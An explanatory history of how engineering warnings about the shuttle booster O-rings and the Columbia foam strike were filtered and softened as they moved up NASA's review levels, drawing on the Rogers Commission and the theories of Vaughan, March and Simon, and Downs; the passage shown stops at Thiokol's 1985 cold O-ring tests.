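# Normalization of Deviance and Filtered Engineering Warnings in the Challenger and Columbia Disasters, and What AI Summarizers Would Repeat

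## How warnings moved up through the shuttle program

NASA flew the space shuttle, a partly reusable spacecraft, from 1981 to 2011 and lost two shuttles with their crews. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on January 28, 1986, killing all seven people aboard. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, usually called the Rogers Commission, traced the loss to a joint between the two lower segments of the right-hand solid rocket motor. The seals in that joint failed, and hot gas escaped and struck the large fuel tank alongside until the tank broke up. The force of the air then tore apart the orbiter, the winged part that carried the crew.

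Columbia broke up while returning to Earth on February 1, 2003, 16 minutes before its scheduled landing, and its crew of seven died. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003), a piece of insulating foam had come off the fuel tank 81.7 seconds after launch, struck the front edge of the left wing and breached it. During re-entry, superheated air entered through the breach and melted the wing's aluminum structure from the inside. Before both the Challenger and Columbia accidents, engineers had worried about the part that failed, but decision-makers either never heard about the concern or heard a milder version of it.

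### The joint and the foam

Each shuttle had two solid rocket boosters, one on either side of the external tank. Morton Thiokol, the contractor in Utah, built the motors as steel-cased segments of propellant, and crews at Kennedy Space Center in Florida stacked them. The segments met at field joints, where a steel tongue (the tang) on one segment fitted into a slot (the clevis) on the other. Two rubber O-rings, one behind the other, ran around each joint to close the gap between the steel parts, and putty on the inner side kept the burning gas away from them. Thiokol expected the pressure at ignition to push the putty outward, compressing the air in front of it and driving the first ring, the primary, into the gap. If the primary failed, Thiokol expected the secondary ring to seal in the same way. A similar joint, also with two O-rings, attached the nozzle.

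The Rogers Commission described two weaknesses in this arrangement. The first was that the tang and clevis bent away from each other as the motor came up to pressure, which engineers called joint rotation. This widened the gap just when the rings had to fill it, and the secondary ring could lose contact with the metal. The second was that holes formed in the putty, some of them made by the air that technicians pumped between the rings to check for leaks. A hole concentrated hot gas into a jet. If the ring had already sealed, the jet ate into its surface (erosion). If it had not, gas got past the ring (blow-by) and the rubber burned away much faster. Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer who worked on the seals, described blow-by as a race between the burning of the ring and its sealing.

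Foam insulation on the external tank kept heat out of the liquid hydrogen and liquid oxygen for the orbiter's main engines, protected the tank from overheating in flight and limited ice on the launch pad. The orbiter was mounted on the side of the tank, so anything that came off the upper part could hit it. The piece that hit Columbia came from the left bipod ramp, a wedge of foam over one of the fittings where struts held the orbiter's nose to the tank. It struck the wing near panel 8 of the reinforced carbon-carbon that shielded the front edge from the heat of re-entry.

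Neither Thiokol nor NASA had expected hot gas to touch the O-rings. When it did and the shuttles still returned safely, both organizations raised the amount of damage they would accept. The sociologist Diane Vaughan, in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), called this pattern the normalization of deviance, in which a group comes to treat a departure from its own standard as normal because earlier departures did no visible harm. It can happen without anyone concealing anything or knowingly breaking a rule.

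### Four levels and a ladder of boards

A warning about a booster was supposed to move up through the Flight Readiness Review, a series of briefings NASA held before every launch. The briefings began with the contractors, at Level IV, and ended at Headquarters in Washington, at Level I.

| Level | Who held it in January 1986 | What it had to pass on |
|---|---|---|
| IV | The contractors, among them Morton Thiokol | Written certification that their hardware was ready to fly |
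| III | NASA's project managers at the field centers; for the boosters, Lawrence Mulloy at Marshall Space Flight Center in Alabama | The contractor's certification with the project's own endorsement |
| II | The program manager, Arnold Aldrich, at Johnson Space Center in Texas | A certification for the whole vehicle, built from the endorsements of each element |
| I | The Associate Administrator for Space Flight, Jesse Moore, at Headquarters | The final finding that the shuttle was ready, with a list of work still open |

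Marshall had its own series of reviews within the shuttle program's. In its appendix on the reviews, the Rogers Commission counted up to five successive briefings at Marshall and named four boards, one each for the solid rocket motor, the booster, the Shuttle Projects Office and the center. The Level I review followed, ten days to two weeks before launch.

Each level of review covered more than the one below it. The motor board could concentrate on the motor, while the booster board had to cover seven subsystems, including the motor. The Shuttle Projects Office was also responsible for the main engines and the external tank, and the Center Board put the result before Marshall's director, William Lucas. At Level I, a single meeting covered the O-rings along with an entire spacecraft. Some shortening was unavoidable, because a Headquarters official who demanded every chart could not have made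 good use of them all. But the readiness papers for Challenger's last flight were several inches thick, and the Rogers Commission found no mention of the O-ring problems in them.

Marshall also had two lines of reporting. Stanley Reinartz, who ran the Shuttle Projects Office, reported to Aldrich on the program and kept Lucas, the center's director, informed. Lucas testified that he had never reported to Aldrich. An engineer could therefore get a concern all the way to Lucas without bringing it any closer to the people who would decide on the launch.

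After the reviews, responsibility passed to the Mission Management Team, which Level I formed anew for each flight. The team took charge 48 hours before launch and stayed in charge until the crew had left the orbiter after landing. A day before launch, it met to close out remaining work, discuss new or continuing anomalies and look at the weather. Between meetings, senior officials encouraged people to report anything new. People could therefore still raise warnings shortly before launch, and because the team remained in charge during the flight, it would also have to deal with damage to a shuttle already in orbit.

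### Ratings, waivers and constraints

NASA rated every component by what would happen if it failed, assuming the most adverse conditions. Criticality 1 meant the loss of the crew or the vehicle, Criticality 2 meant the loss of the mission, and Criticality 3 covered everything else. An R after the number stood for redundancy. A part rated 1R had a backup, and the crew or vehicle would be lost only if both failed. Removing the R therefore made a rating more serious, which is easy to misread. NASA removed the R from the field joint's rating in December 1982, yet most of the problem reports that Thiokol and Marshall wrote afterwards still listed the joint as 1R. The Rogers Commission found the old rating in Marshall's tracking system more than five weeks after the accident.

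A Criticality 1 part could fly only with a waiver, because the program required every subsystem to be at least "fail-safe", able to suffer one failure and still bring the mission to a successful end. The rule exempted the primary structure, the pressure vessels and the thermal protection system, so the heat shielding that failed on Columbia never had to meet it. Each waiver rested on a written justification, the "rationale for retention", in the Critical Items List. Managers could look up there why NASA had accepted a part without a backup, but only if they already knew that the backup was missing.

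Launch constraints worked flight by flight. Under a 1980 Marshall letter, any open problem rated 1, 1R, 2 or 2R held up launches until engineers had resolved it or had good reason to conclude that it would not occur on the next vehicle. Mulloy, however, told the Rogers Commission that in practice a constraint meant presenting data at the readiness review on whether the latest damage lay within the "experience base", the range already seen on earlier flights and in tests, and whether the earlier reasons for accepting it still held. Unlike the letter, this standard allowed damage to recur on every flight as long as it got no worse.

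Mulloy imposed the constraint on the boosters in 1985 and waived it before each launch. NASA's rules required the project to tell Level II about any such constraint, but nobody did.

### Problem reports

Marshall tracked open problems between the periodic readiness reviews in a running file called the Problem Assessment System, which gave each problem a record number, a criticality rating and a history of what engineers had done about it. Until March 1983, the Level III projects had to report every problem, trend and closure on flight-critical hardware to Level II. The program then limited the requirement to hardware shared by several elements and the physical interfaces between them. Martin Raines, the safety director at Johnson, had submitted the change and later explained it as streamlining for a shuttle that had moved from test flights to routine operation.

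The Rogers Commission reviewed the distribution lists for Marshall's monthly problem reports from 1984 and 1985 and found that none of the reports had gone to Level II management. One copy went to an engineer in Johnson's flight control division. A safety contractor at Johnson received a statistical summary without the descriptions of the problems.

NASA had a separate reporting channel for in-flight anomalies, its formal label for unexpected events during a mission. A project had to log each one, explain it and submit it through Level II for a signed closeout, but these requirements applied only to events labeled as anomalies. Aldrich testified to the Rogers Commission that the booster project had not treated O-ring erosion as an anomaly in what it sent him, so no report on it passed from one flight to the next. Wiley Bunn, Marshall's director of reliability and quality assurance, told the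 commission that erosion and blow-by did count as anomalies within the center. The rules did little to settle the matter, because they were spread over many documents and officials disagreed about which applied to whom.

NASA's safety staff might have caught the discrepancy, but Bunn's office reported to the Marshall directorate that oversaw development of the same hardware. The Chief Engineer at Headquarters, who had overall responsibility for safety, had a staff of 20. One spent a quarter of his time on the shuttle's maintainability, reliability and quality, and another spent a tenth.

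### What a chain of summaries does to a doubt

In *Organizations* (1958), James March and Herbert Simon used the term "uncertainty absorption" for what happens when someone draws a conclusion from a body of evidence and passes on the conclusion without the evidence. The recipient can then hardly judge the inference and has to trust whoever made it. This happens in such a chain even when everyone in it is competent and honest. Several of the 1985 reviews listed damage to a nozzle seal as "primary O-ring erosion within experience base". A manager reading that line could learn that someone had considered the damage and was satisfied, but not how deep the burn was, how many flights the "experience" consisted of, or whether any engineer disagreed.

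The economist Anthony Downs examined in *Inside Bureaucracy* (1967) how officials screen information as it rises through a tall hierarchy. The losses multiply with each level. If every level passes on a share *p* of what it receives, *p*ⁿ is left after *n* levels. If each level drops half, 1/64 of the information, or about 1.6 percent, is left after six levels.

Suppose a report carries one important caveat, and each of five levels has an 80 percent chance of keeping it. The caveat reaches the top with probability 0.8⁵, or about 33 percent, even though each summarizer does well by ordinary standards. For it to reach the top 90 percent of the time, each level would have to keep it about 98 percent of the time.

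This toy model wrongly treats the levels as independent. Mulloy often briefed the Projects Board, the Center Board and Level I in turn, so a caveat missing from his charts was likely to be missing at all three levels. The model also ignores side channels. A second, independent route with the same 33 percent odds would raise the chance of the caveat arriving to about 55 percent. The shuttle program formally had several routes, but Marshall supplied the booster information for the readiness reviews, the problem reports and the anomaly closeouts.

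### Seven ways to lose a warning

Information can be lost on its way to the top, but a warning can also arrive there weakened. Seven ways of filtering warnings recur in the shuttle records, and some look like good administration.

The simplest form of filtering is *omission*, in which a presenter leaves the matter out. The O-ring erosion on the shuttle's second flight did not come up in any readiness review for the third. In *compression*, the presenter keeps the matter in but shortens it, which is harder to object to because everything that remains may be true. For example, a briefing of more than twenty charts at the booster board was cut to two at Level I.

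*Reclassification* changes a problem's category without changing the facts. Erosion that counts as an anomaly needs an explanation and a signature, but erosion "within experience base" does not. *Closure* marks a problem as dealt with, sometimes while its physical cause is still there, and unintentionally gives the next reader a reason to stop looking.

Another operation is *removal of the dissenter*, in which the decision, or the report of it, goes forward without the person who objects. On the night before Challenger's launch, four Thiokol managers held the company's final review among themselves after the engineers had made their case. A further operation, *reversal of the burden of proof*, means asking whether anyone can show that the shuttle is unsafe, instead of whether it is safe to fly. An engineer who is right about a danger may not have enough data to prove it. Robert Lund, Thiokol's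 vice president of engineering, told the Rogers Commission that "we had to prove to them that we weren't ready".

Finally, *routing rules* determine who hears of a problem at all. Mulloy did not tell Aldrich about Thiokol's objections because he considered them a Level III issue, already resolved, with no launch criterion violated. The budget for new motor casings, which Marshall sought in 1985 to test changes to the joints, also bypassed Aldrich and went directly between Marshall and Headquarters. Aldrich testified that if it had gone through his office, he would have seen that something was going on that he ought to know about.

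## The booster joint, 1977–1984: from design flaw to accepted erosion

Thiokol discovered the flaw in the booster joint in September 1977, three and a half years before the first shuttle flight. The company filled a motor case with water and raised the pressure to about one and a half times that of an ignited motor, mainly to find out whether the steel was strong enough, which it was. Instruments attached to a port between the two O-rings showed that the tang and clevis bent apart under load. Thiokol had calculated that they would press toward each other and squeeze the rings tighter. Arnold Thompson, Thiokol's supervisor of structures, told the Rogers Commission that the gap at the primary ring had opened by as much as 0.052 inch.

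*The Challenger Accident*, a chapter in the official history of Marshall Space Flight Center, attributes the bending to a difference in stiffness. The joint was thicker than the case walls on either side, so when the walls bulged outward, they levered it open. Both rings leaked before the test ended, and engineers later found pinches and cuts in each.

Thiokol still reported "a complete success". The company had put the same rings through 20 cycles of pressure and release, and they leaked only in the last few. Its engineers thought that each cycle had pushed the rubber a little farther into the gap until it bunched up and tore, and that a single launch would not cause this wear. Thiokol proposed careful assembly and small metal clips, called shims, to keep the joint centered, and it scheduled no further tests of the gap itself.

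Engineers at Marshall drew the opposite conclusion. Glenn Eudy, the center's chief engineer for the motor, had already written on September 2, after the assembly of a development motor, that he would rather correct the design than rely on shims. He asked for the findings in a form the director of science and engineering could review. In October, his colleague Leon Ray compared the options in a study of joint leakage. Ray called "no change" unacceptable and recommended a redesigned tang and tighter tolerances on the clevis.

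### Two memos without a reply

Ray also wrote the next two warnings. John Miller, who headed Marshall's solid rocket motor branch and agreed with him, signed them. In the first, dated January 9, 1978, they told Eudy that they saw "no valid reason for not designing to accepted standards" and that proper shimming was mandatory to prevent hot gas leaks and "resulting catastrophic failure". The subject line was much milder, a "restatement of position" on acceptance criteria and shim requirements.

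That summer, engineers got better measurements by pressurizing a structural test article with a pressure gauge between the rings. Ray told the Rogers Commission that as the joint opened and the space between the rings grew, the pressure there fell below that of the outside air. When the case reached 700 to 800 pounds per square inch (psi), the pressure between the rings returned to atmospheric. Outside air had got in, which meant that the secondary ring, the backup seal, had come off its seat. A motor in flight ran at about 1,000 psi, so this was happening within the normal operating range. Thiokol acknowledged that some of the oil used to pressurize the case had slipped past the rings, but blamed the repeated test cycles and argued that the test pressure was higher than in flight. It also distrusted the instruments that measured the gap.

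In the second memo, dated January 19, 1979, Miller and Ray called Thiokol's position on the joint "completely unacceptable" and gave three reasons. The opening joint forced the primary ring to seal by squeezing out into the gap, contrary to industry and government practice. The secondary ring could lose contact with the metal altogether. The contract required every high-pressure seal to be verifiable, but tests had shown this one to be unsatisfactory. A copy went to George Hardy, then manager of the booster project. Thiokol apparently received neither memo, and the commission found no reply from Eudy to Miller.

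Although nobody answered the memos in writing, Eudy testified that he had received them and worked through the problem in meetings and calls with Ray, Miller and Thiokol. Hardy could not recall the memo but remembered the arguments over shims and rotation. James Kingsbury, the director of science and engineering, did not remember the discussions, although Eudy felt reasonably certain that the information had reached him. Ray told investigators that communication at Marshall was very good and that he felt free to telephone anybody. He had been heard and had lost the argument, but without a written answer he had no stated reasons to contest.

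In February 1979, Ray took the problem to two O-ring manufacturers, Precision Rubber Products and Parker Seal, and Eudy joined him at Precision. They presented a gap of 0.041 inch. Ray reported back that the O-ring "was being asked to perform beyond its intended design" and that the manufacturer thought NASA should consider a different type of seal. The commission attributed the remark to Precision, while *The Challenger Accident* attributes it to Parker; Ray testified that both companies reacted the same way. Eudy instead concluded that the manufacturers had no experience with a gap of that size, so NASA would have to go by its own data.

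The best evidence for the joint came from seven full-size motors that Thiokol fired on the ground between July 1977 and February 1980. Thiokol took them apart afterward and found no erosion on any O-ring. Those results persuaded Eudy, who told the commission that he had considered the joint satisfactory to fly on engineering grounds alone. But the firings were easier on the joint than a launch would be. The motors lay on their sides, and after assembly engineers crawled through the hollow center of the propellant and packed extra putty into any gaps, the kind that would later let hot gas through to the O-rings.

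By then the cases were in production. Eudy estimated that a redesign would have taken about two years, though he denied that schedule or cost had influenced him. NASA settled on shims. Ray had wanted three sizes so that crews could fit each joint as tightly as possible, but Thiokol preferred one standard thickness of 0.035 inch because it was simpler to stock. The shims squeezed the rings harder at assembly, but Eudy agreed under questioning that they did nothing about the movement of the tang and clevis.

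Marshall's managers also had a reason to side with the contractor. The center had built its reputation on liquid-fueled rockets, and its director, William Lucas, said it relied on Thiokol for expertise in solid ones. Miller recalled that someone in his position did not push a point and back superiors into a corner. Ben Powers, another Marshall engineer, said that after being turned down "over and over," he and his colleagues accepted the joint would not change and did the best they could with it.

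### Redundant on paper, doubtful in the text

In 1980, NASA convened a committee to check whether the whole shuttle was fit to fly. Its propulsion panel, under General Thomas Morgan, again raised concerns about the joint. The panel noticed that the leak check pushed the primary ring toward the wrong side of its groove, so the ring would have to move back at ignition before it could seal. The panel asked for full-scale firings at propellant temperatures from 40 to 90 degrees Fahrenheit and for a burst test with one ring removed.

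The panel had also wanted to know whether anyone had verified the backup seal. Someone the commission did not identify told the panel by telephone that the second ring was there mainly to test the first and that redundancy was not a requirement. Hardy testified that this was "totally foreign" to him, because the design called for redundancy.

NASA replied that its completed tests, together with those scheduled for a new lightweight case, satisfied the intent of the recommendations, and the committee accepted this answer. Hardy believed, but was not sure, that somebody had run the test with one ring missing. *The Challenger Accident* reports that NASA did not carry out the program the panel had asked for before the first flight.

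On November 24, 1980, the joint was added to the Critical Items List as 1R, the rating for a part with a working backup. The entry below the rating did not support it. Because of joint rotation, nobody could verify the secondary seal once the motor passed about 40 percent of its maximum expected pressure, and it was "not known" whether the ring would reseal if the primary failed after that point. When the commission showed this wording to Arnold Aldrich, who later ran the shuttle program at Level II, he said he would have rated the joint 1. Anyone who saw only the 1R rating would have thought the joint had a working backup and would have had no reason to read the entry that put this in doubt.

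### The R comes off

High-pressure tests in May 1982 and tests of the lightweight case finally convinced Marshall's management that Ray was right about the secondary ring. The center changed the rating to Criticality 1 on December 17. The new entry listed a leak past the primary ring as a single failure that could destroy the vehicle and kill the crew.

To justify flying anyway, Thiokol engineer Howard McIntosh had written a rationale for relying on one ring. He cited leak tests, burst tests, ground firings and the Air Force's Titan III rocket, which flew safely with a single O-ring in each joint. The Titan comparison was weaker than it looked, because the Titan joint had tightly fitting insulation in front of its ring and a shorter, stiffer tang. Although McIntosh was arguing that one ring was enough, he also cited a movement of only 0.030 inch, measured in the lightweight case, as a sign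 that the secondary ring would stay seated. He told the commission that he had been hoping to get back the joint's 1R rating, which classified it as redundant.

Managers at Marshall had their own interpretation of the new rating. Judson Lovingood, deputy manager of the Shuttle Projects Office, explained that the backup would be lost only if two things went wrong. The parts of a joint had to fall at the bad end of their tolerances, leaving the rings with too little squeeze, and the primary ring had to fail late, after about 170 milliseconds, when the joint had already opened. If it failed sooner, the secondary ring would still be in position to seal the joint. Hardy and Lawrence Mulloy, who had succeeded Hardy as booster manager in November 1982, agreed that the joint was redundant in all but the worst cases.

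This argument was sensible if the measurements behind it were right. But Ray and Miller disputed Thiokol's figures for how far the joint opened, and the "referee" test meant to settle the dispute was unfinished when Challenger flew. The argument also covered only the dimensions of the parts, not how quickly cold rubber would spring back. And nobody had written the point about tolerances into the Critical Items List or the waiver, where a skeptic might have challenged it.

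Glynn Lunney, Aldrich's predecessor at Level II, remembered hearing it from Mulloy, probably by telephone. Lunney approved the waiver in March 1983, believing that the joint would have two working seals most of the time. Nobody objected, so his office processed the paperwork without discussing it at a program control board meeting. Michael Weeks, a deputy to the Associate Administrator for Space Flight, signed for Headquarters on March 28. According to the Rogers Commission's appendix on the reviews, Mulloy had already told the Level I readiness review on March 17 that the change was not an open item. The next shuttle, STS-6, lifted off on April 4. Aldrich and a colleague who had worked on the waiver said that NASA approved it so this flight could go ahead, but Weeks denied any connection.

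Weeks told the commission that he had relied partly on the 1980 committee, whose panel had asked for more tests of the joint. When Alton Keel, the commission's executive director, pressed him on whether he had considered the seal redundant, Weeks answered that he thought it was "to a degree redundant".

The written warning was more severe than what managers heard in conversation, although warnings usually become milder as they are written up. Managers who had heard the spoken reassurance read the document with it in mind. Milton Silveira, the Chief Engineer at Headquarters, had not known of the change. He told the commission that if he had known in 1982 that the seal was not redundant, he would have insisted on starting a design change right away.

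In May 1982, NASA chose Hercules, a rival of Thiokol, as subcontractor for a lighter motor case of graphite fiber. Its joints included a "capture feature", a steel lip on the tang that fitted over the inner leg of the clevis and kept the joint from rotating. Ray recalled that Marshall's engineers debated putting the lip on the steel motors as well, but decided to wait for test results. The first full-scale firing of the new case did not take place until October 1984.

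### The first burned ring

An O-ring had already burned in flight by the time NASA dropped the R, for redundant, from the joint's criticality rating. After STS-2 in November 1981, engineers found that hot gas had eroded a primary ring in the right booster to a depth of 0.053 inch. The ring was about a quarter of an inch thick, and no field joint on any recovered booster ever showed deeper erosion. Marshall blamed a hole in the putty about as wide as a pencil. Humidity and heat had made the putty tacky during assembly, and the project office expected refrigerating it beforehand to solve the problem.

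Marshall notified Headquarters of the erosion on STS-2. The commission's source for it was a memorandum of December 8, 1981, to NASA's administrator, James Beggs. But nobody raised the erosion at any level of the readiness reviews for the next flight, although presenters mentioned other anomalies and noted that those did not involve critical hardware. Marshall also did not enter the erosion in its problem tracking system, so it had no record number and nobody had to close it. After STS-6, inspectors found holes in the putty of both nozzle joints and signs of heat on the O-rings, but nobody raised these in the reviews for the following flight either. The damage from both missions first came up in a readiness review on March 2, 1984, more than two years after STS-2.

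### A leak check that made holes

The leak check was meant to show that the primary ring could hold pressure, but the putty on its far side could also hold some. At 50 psi, a joint might pass because the putty was stopping the gas, even if the ring was not sealing. The problem grew in the summer of 1983, when the original manufacturer had stopped making its putty and NASA switched to a replacement that was harder to pack and gave less protection from heat. Failed checks were also expensive because crews then had to take the boosters apart and restack them.

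Thiokol and NASA responded by raising the test pressure, first to 100 psi and then to 200 psi for the field joints, starting with flight 41-B in early 1984. At 200 psi the gas would break through the putty if the primary ring leaked, so a leaking ring could no longer pass the test. But the test gas also blew more holes in the putty, usually about an inch wide, and a jet of hot gas could reach the primary ring through them at ignition.

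Damage became more common as the pressure went up. The commission counted one field joint anomaly in the first nine flights. After the change to 200 psi, more than half of the missions had one. These are the figures for the nozzle joints, which went to 200 psi later:

| Leak-check pressure, nozzle joint | Flights with erosion or blow-by |
|---|---|
| 50 psi | 12 percent |
| 100 psi | 56 percent |
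| 200 psi | 88 percent |

Each group contains only about eight flights, and the new putty arrived just before the higher pressures, so the effects of the two changes cannot be separated. The numbers are still consistent with the mechanism engineers had identified. Brian Russell of Thiokol concluded in April 1984 that the higher pressure might make erosion more likely, and he and Mulloy later testified that they had known the leak check could create holes. According to *The Challenger Accident*, nobody had done even an elementary statistical analysis comparing leak-check pressure with O-ring damage.

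Mulloy defended the choice before the Rogers Commission, saying that it was the only way to be sure the primary ring had passed its test and that he had not been trying to damage the putty. NASA was choosing between a ring that might never seal and a sealed ring that might burn a little. The second risk was easier to accept, provided that somebody could show how much a ring could burn.

### Five thousandths of an inch

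Flight 41-B returned in February 1984 with erosion in one field joint and one nozzle joint, each about 0.04 inch deep. This time Thiokol filed a problem report, titled "slight char condition". At Marshall, Miller warned Hardy on February 28 that a failure of the putty could lead to "burning both O-rings and subsequent catastrophic failure". The next day, Keith Coates of the booster engineering office complained that Thiokol had not shown how well an eroded ring would seal, and that Ray still did not accept the company's figures for joint rotation.

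Thiokol had an answer to the first complaint by March 8, when it briefed Mulloy and the Shuttle Projects Office for the next flight, 41-C. It had calculated that a jet of gas could erode a ring by at most 0.090 inch. In the laboratory, a ring with 0.095 inch of simulated erosion had held a seal at 3,000 psi, three times the pressure in the motor. The worst predicted damage was therefore smaller than damage that a ring had been shown to survive. The margin was

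(0.095 − 0.090) / 0.090 ≈ 5.6 percent,

or five thousandths of an inch. When Keel confronted Mulloy with this figure in 1986, Mulloy had just been describing a much wider margin. Later tests had shown a ring sealing with 0.125 inch gone, he said, and the deepest erosion in any field joint was 0.053 inch, "a factor of two and a half".

The five percent margin understates the case for flying. The ring had sealed with 0.095 inch missing, so the true limit was higher, and the predicted maximum of 0.090 inch was well above any erosion seen in flight. The greater weakness was that this maximum applied only if the primary ring sealed, as Mulloy explained to the commission. It set no limit on erosion once hot gas was flowing past the ring. The calculation also did not resolve the dispute over joint rotation.

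The March 8 briefing was the first readiness review in which the commission found the idea of "acceptable" erosion. Mulloy took the same argument to the Center Board on March 20 and to Level I at the end of the month. (The commission's main report gives the latter date as March 30, and its appendix gives March 27.) Marshall named holes in the putty as the most probable cause and recommended flying 41-C while accepting that gas might reach the rings. Level I agreed. Headquarters therefore knew about both the erosion and the reasons for tolerating it.

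An entry for March 8 in Marshall's tracking system contained the same two numbers and the conclusion that the problem was "not a constraint to future launches". It also contained an acknowledgment that erosion might happen again, which under the center's own 1980 rule should have made the problem a launch constraint.

George Morefield, chief engineer at United Space Boosters, attended the briefing and knew the Titan's history. Mulloy had asked for his opinion, and the next day Morefield wrote that "some concern remains". Titan had flown more than a thousand such joints without a failure, but he thought the shuttle's joint was more likely to fail, especially because its secondary seal might not always work. He suggested that a panel examine whether the joint needed putty at all.

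On April 5, NASA's deputy administrator, Hans Mark, ordered a formal review of how the joints were sealed. Lawrence Wear, who managed the motor under Mulloy, passed the order to Thiokol in a letter dated April 13, asking the company to determine whether the erosion was acceptable and, if so, why. By then, three boards had already accepted it and 41-C had flown. The order was separate from the readiness reviews, so no launch had to wait for the answer. Thiokol sent a plan in May, and Mark left NASA that spring. The final response did not come until August 1985.

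Marshall's engineers kept pressing Thiokol, and in a telephone conference on June 7 they said that design changes were necessary. Thiokol's engineers discussed this afterwards and decided they could not agree that a change was mandatory. Small-scale firings that year pointed to holes in the putty as the main cause of the erosion, and in tests without putty the rings were undamaged. The managers took this as confirmation that the joint was basically sound and that the problem was in its assembly. Mulloy called it "an O-ring erosion problem not a joint leak problem". He also admitted that it was nothing to be proud of, and recalled that nobody had ever recommended grounding the shuttle until the erosion stopped.

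Meanwhile, the erosion received less and less attention in the reviews. When 41-C came back with 0.034 inch of erosion in a nozzle joint, Thiokol discussed the damage at the lowest Marshall board and prepared charts for the Center Board, but did not present them. Nobody mentioned the damage at Level I. On the next flight, 41-D, two more rings eroded, and inspectors found a little soot behind one of them, the first sign that gas had got past a primary ring in one of these joints. A Marshall bulletin described the heat damage as typical of previous flights.

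At the Shuttle Projects Board on September 19, 1984, Mulloy reported that the maximum possible erosion was less than the "allowable" erosion, the first use of that word in a readiness review. He used it again before the Center Board the next day and at Level I on September 26. In engineering, an allowable is a limit that designers set in advance, but the designers of this joint had not allowed for any erosion. The next two flights returned with undamaged rings.

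## What each review level was told about the O-rings, 1985 to January 1986

After two flights with undamaged O-rings, the erosion returned in January 1985 and appeared on eight of the next ten flights. The Rogers Commission's *Flight Readiness Review Treatment of O-ring Problems*, an appendix to its main report, sets the damage from each flight beside the charts presenters showed at each review level. The table lists the ten flights in launch order, which NASA's mission codes did not follow.

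| Flight | Damage (depth of erosion in inches) | Lower Marshall boards | Level I |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51-C, Jan. 24, 1985 | Two field joints, up to 0.038; blow-by there and in both nozzle joints | Long briefings at two boards, naming cold as a factor; no detail at the Center Board | Two charts; "acceptable risk" |
| 51-D, Apr. 12 | Both nozzle joints, up to 0.068 | Nothing | Nothing |
| 51-B, Apr. 29 | Left nozzle joint: primary ring 0.171, secondary 0.032, blow-by; right nozzle joint 0.005 | Detailed analysis | "Closed", with a stronger leak check as the remedy |
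| 51-G, June 17 | Both nozzle joints, up to 0.023, with blow-by | Nothing | Nothing |
| 51-F, July 29 | Heat on one nozzle ring, no erosion | Absence of damage | Absence of damage |
| 51-I, Aug. 27 | Left nozzle joint, up to 0.064 | Damage described at the booster board, then "within experience base" | "Within experience base" |
| 51-J, Oct. 3 | None | "TBD", then "nominal" | No wording given |
| 61-A, Oct. 30 | Right nozzle joint, 0.075; blow-by in two field joints | "Within experience base" | Nozzle erosion "within previously accepted experience" |
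| 61-B, Nov. 26 | Both nozzle joints, up to 0.039; blow-by in one | Damage described at the booster board, then "within experience base" | "No 61-B flight anomalies" |
| 61-C, Jan. 12, 1986 | One nozzle joint, 0.011; one field joint, 0.004; blow-by in the other nozzle joint | Boards met before the boosters were available for inspection | "No 61-C Flight Anomalies" |

The commission found no mention of the damage on 51-D or 51-G in any readiness review, but the good news from 51-F reached three review levels within three weeks. Timing explains part of the difference. In the spring of 1985, Thiokol was taking nozzles apart weeks after a flight, often when the reviews for the next flight were over, so a finding could easily miss all of them. By August it was working much faster.

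### From twenty-six charts to one entry

The O-rings on 51-C were at 53°F at launch, colder than on any earlier flight. Hot gas got past the primary rings in two field joints, which Boisjoly said had never happened in that kind of joint. In the right booster, soot had blackened the grease behind the primary ring along a 110-degree arc. The secondary ring showed the effects of heat for the first time on any flight. Chemists found the remains of both putty and O-ring in the black material.

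On January 31, Mulloy, the booster manager, sent an urgent message to Lawrence Wear, who managed the motor under him, about the coming review for mission 51-E. The Rogers Commission's chapter *An Accident Rooted in History* quotes the message, in which he asked for every incident of erosion or blow-by, the reasons for accepting them, and the most probable explanation of what had happened on 51-C. He would accept a chart with blanks if Thiokol did not have everything that day.

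Thiokol answered on February 8 with its most detailed analysis so far, 26 charts for Mulloy's booster board. It concluded that low temperature had "enhanced probability of blow-by" and that 51-C had gone through the worst temperature change in Florida's history. Thiokol said the next flight could behave the same way, yet judged the condition "not desirable but ... acceptable".

Four days later, Mulloy and Thiokol took a slightly shorter version to the Shuttle Projects Board. It kept the point about temperature, but the problem summary now called the blow-by an "acceptable risk", and a list of action items showed the O-ring questions as "closed". Both briefings also described the secondary ring as a redundant seal, two years after NASA had officially decided it was not.

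On February 14, Mulloy did not go into detail before Marshall's Center Board. Alton Keel, the commission's executive director, told him that people who had been there remembered no mention of erosion, but Mulloy maintained that he had given a summary. At the Level I review a week later, the problem had been reduced to a single entry. It listed hot gas past the primary rings in two joints and gave the resolution as "acceptable risk because of limited exposure and redundancy", with a reference to the review for flight 41-C. Working from the charts, the commission found no mention of temperature in the Level I report. It received a videotape of Mulloy's presentation only after publishing its own report, and it printed a transcript of his remarks alongside the charts in the appendix.

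The reference that seemed to offer support was to the 41-C review, which Level I had held in March 1984, five months before the first flight with blow-by in a field or nozzle joint. The 0.090-inch erosion limit accepted at that review applied only when the primary ring sealed, and on 51-C gas had got past the ring. A Headquarters official who looked up the earlier charts would have found a calculation that did not cover the new damage.

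Mulloy explained the shortening in testimony to the Rogers Commission in May 1986. Level I reviews were limited to about four hours, "not two days", so there had to be "a screening and a summary" on the way up. He said anyone who wanted more could ask for the full briefing and he would arrange it. Large organizations do work this way, but officials could ask for more about the cold only if they already knew it had come up.

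Mulloy also defended leaving temperature out. Thiokol had concluded that the erosion on 51-C was consistent with earlier erosion, which in his view "kind of refutes" the idea that the cold had made much difference. Keel objected that Thiokol had linked the cold to blow-by, not to the depth of erosion, and that the blow-by on 51-C was the worst yet. Mulloy replied that Thiokol had called it acceptable anyway, and Keel conceded the point. Marshall had dropped the warning about temperature, but Thiokol had given that warning along with its judgment that flying was acceptable.

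Mission 51-E never flew. Its payload had problems, so NASA launched 51-D next, and the 51-D reviews did not cover the 51-C damage again. By early April, Thiokol had dismantled the 51-C nozzles and found blow-by in both joints. Thiokol told Mulloy on April 8, but no one raised the finding at the Projects Board on April 17 or at Level I on April 23.

### Ten minutes at 50 degrees

The damage on 51-C prompted Thiokol to measure how well cold O-rings spring back. Its engineers squeezed a ring between two metal plates as tightly as a joint would, then pulled the plates apart about as fast and as far as a motor case expands at ignition. At 100°F the ring stayed in contact with the plates. At 75°F it lost contact for 2.4 seconds. At 50°F it had not regained contact after ten minutes, when the engineers stopped the test.

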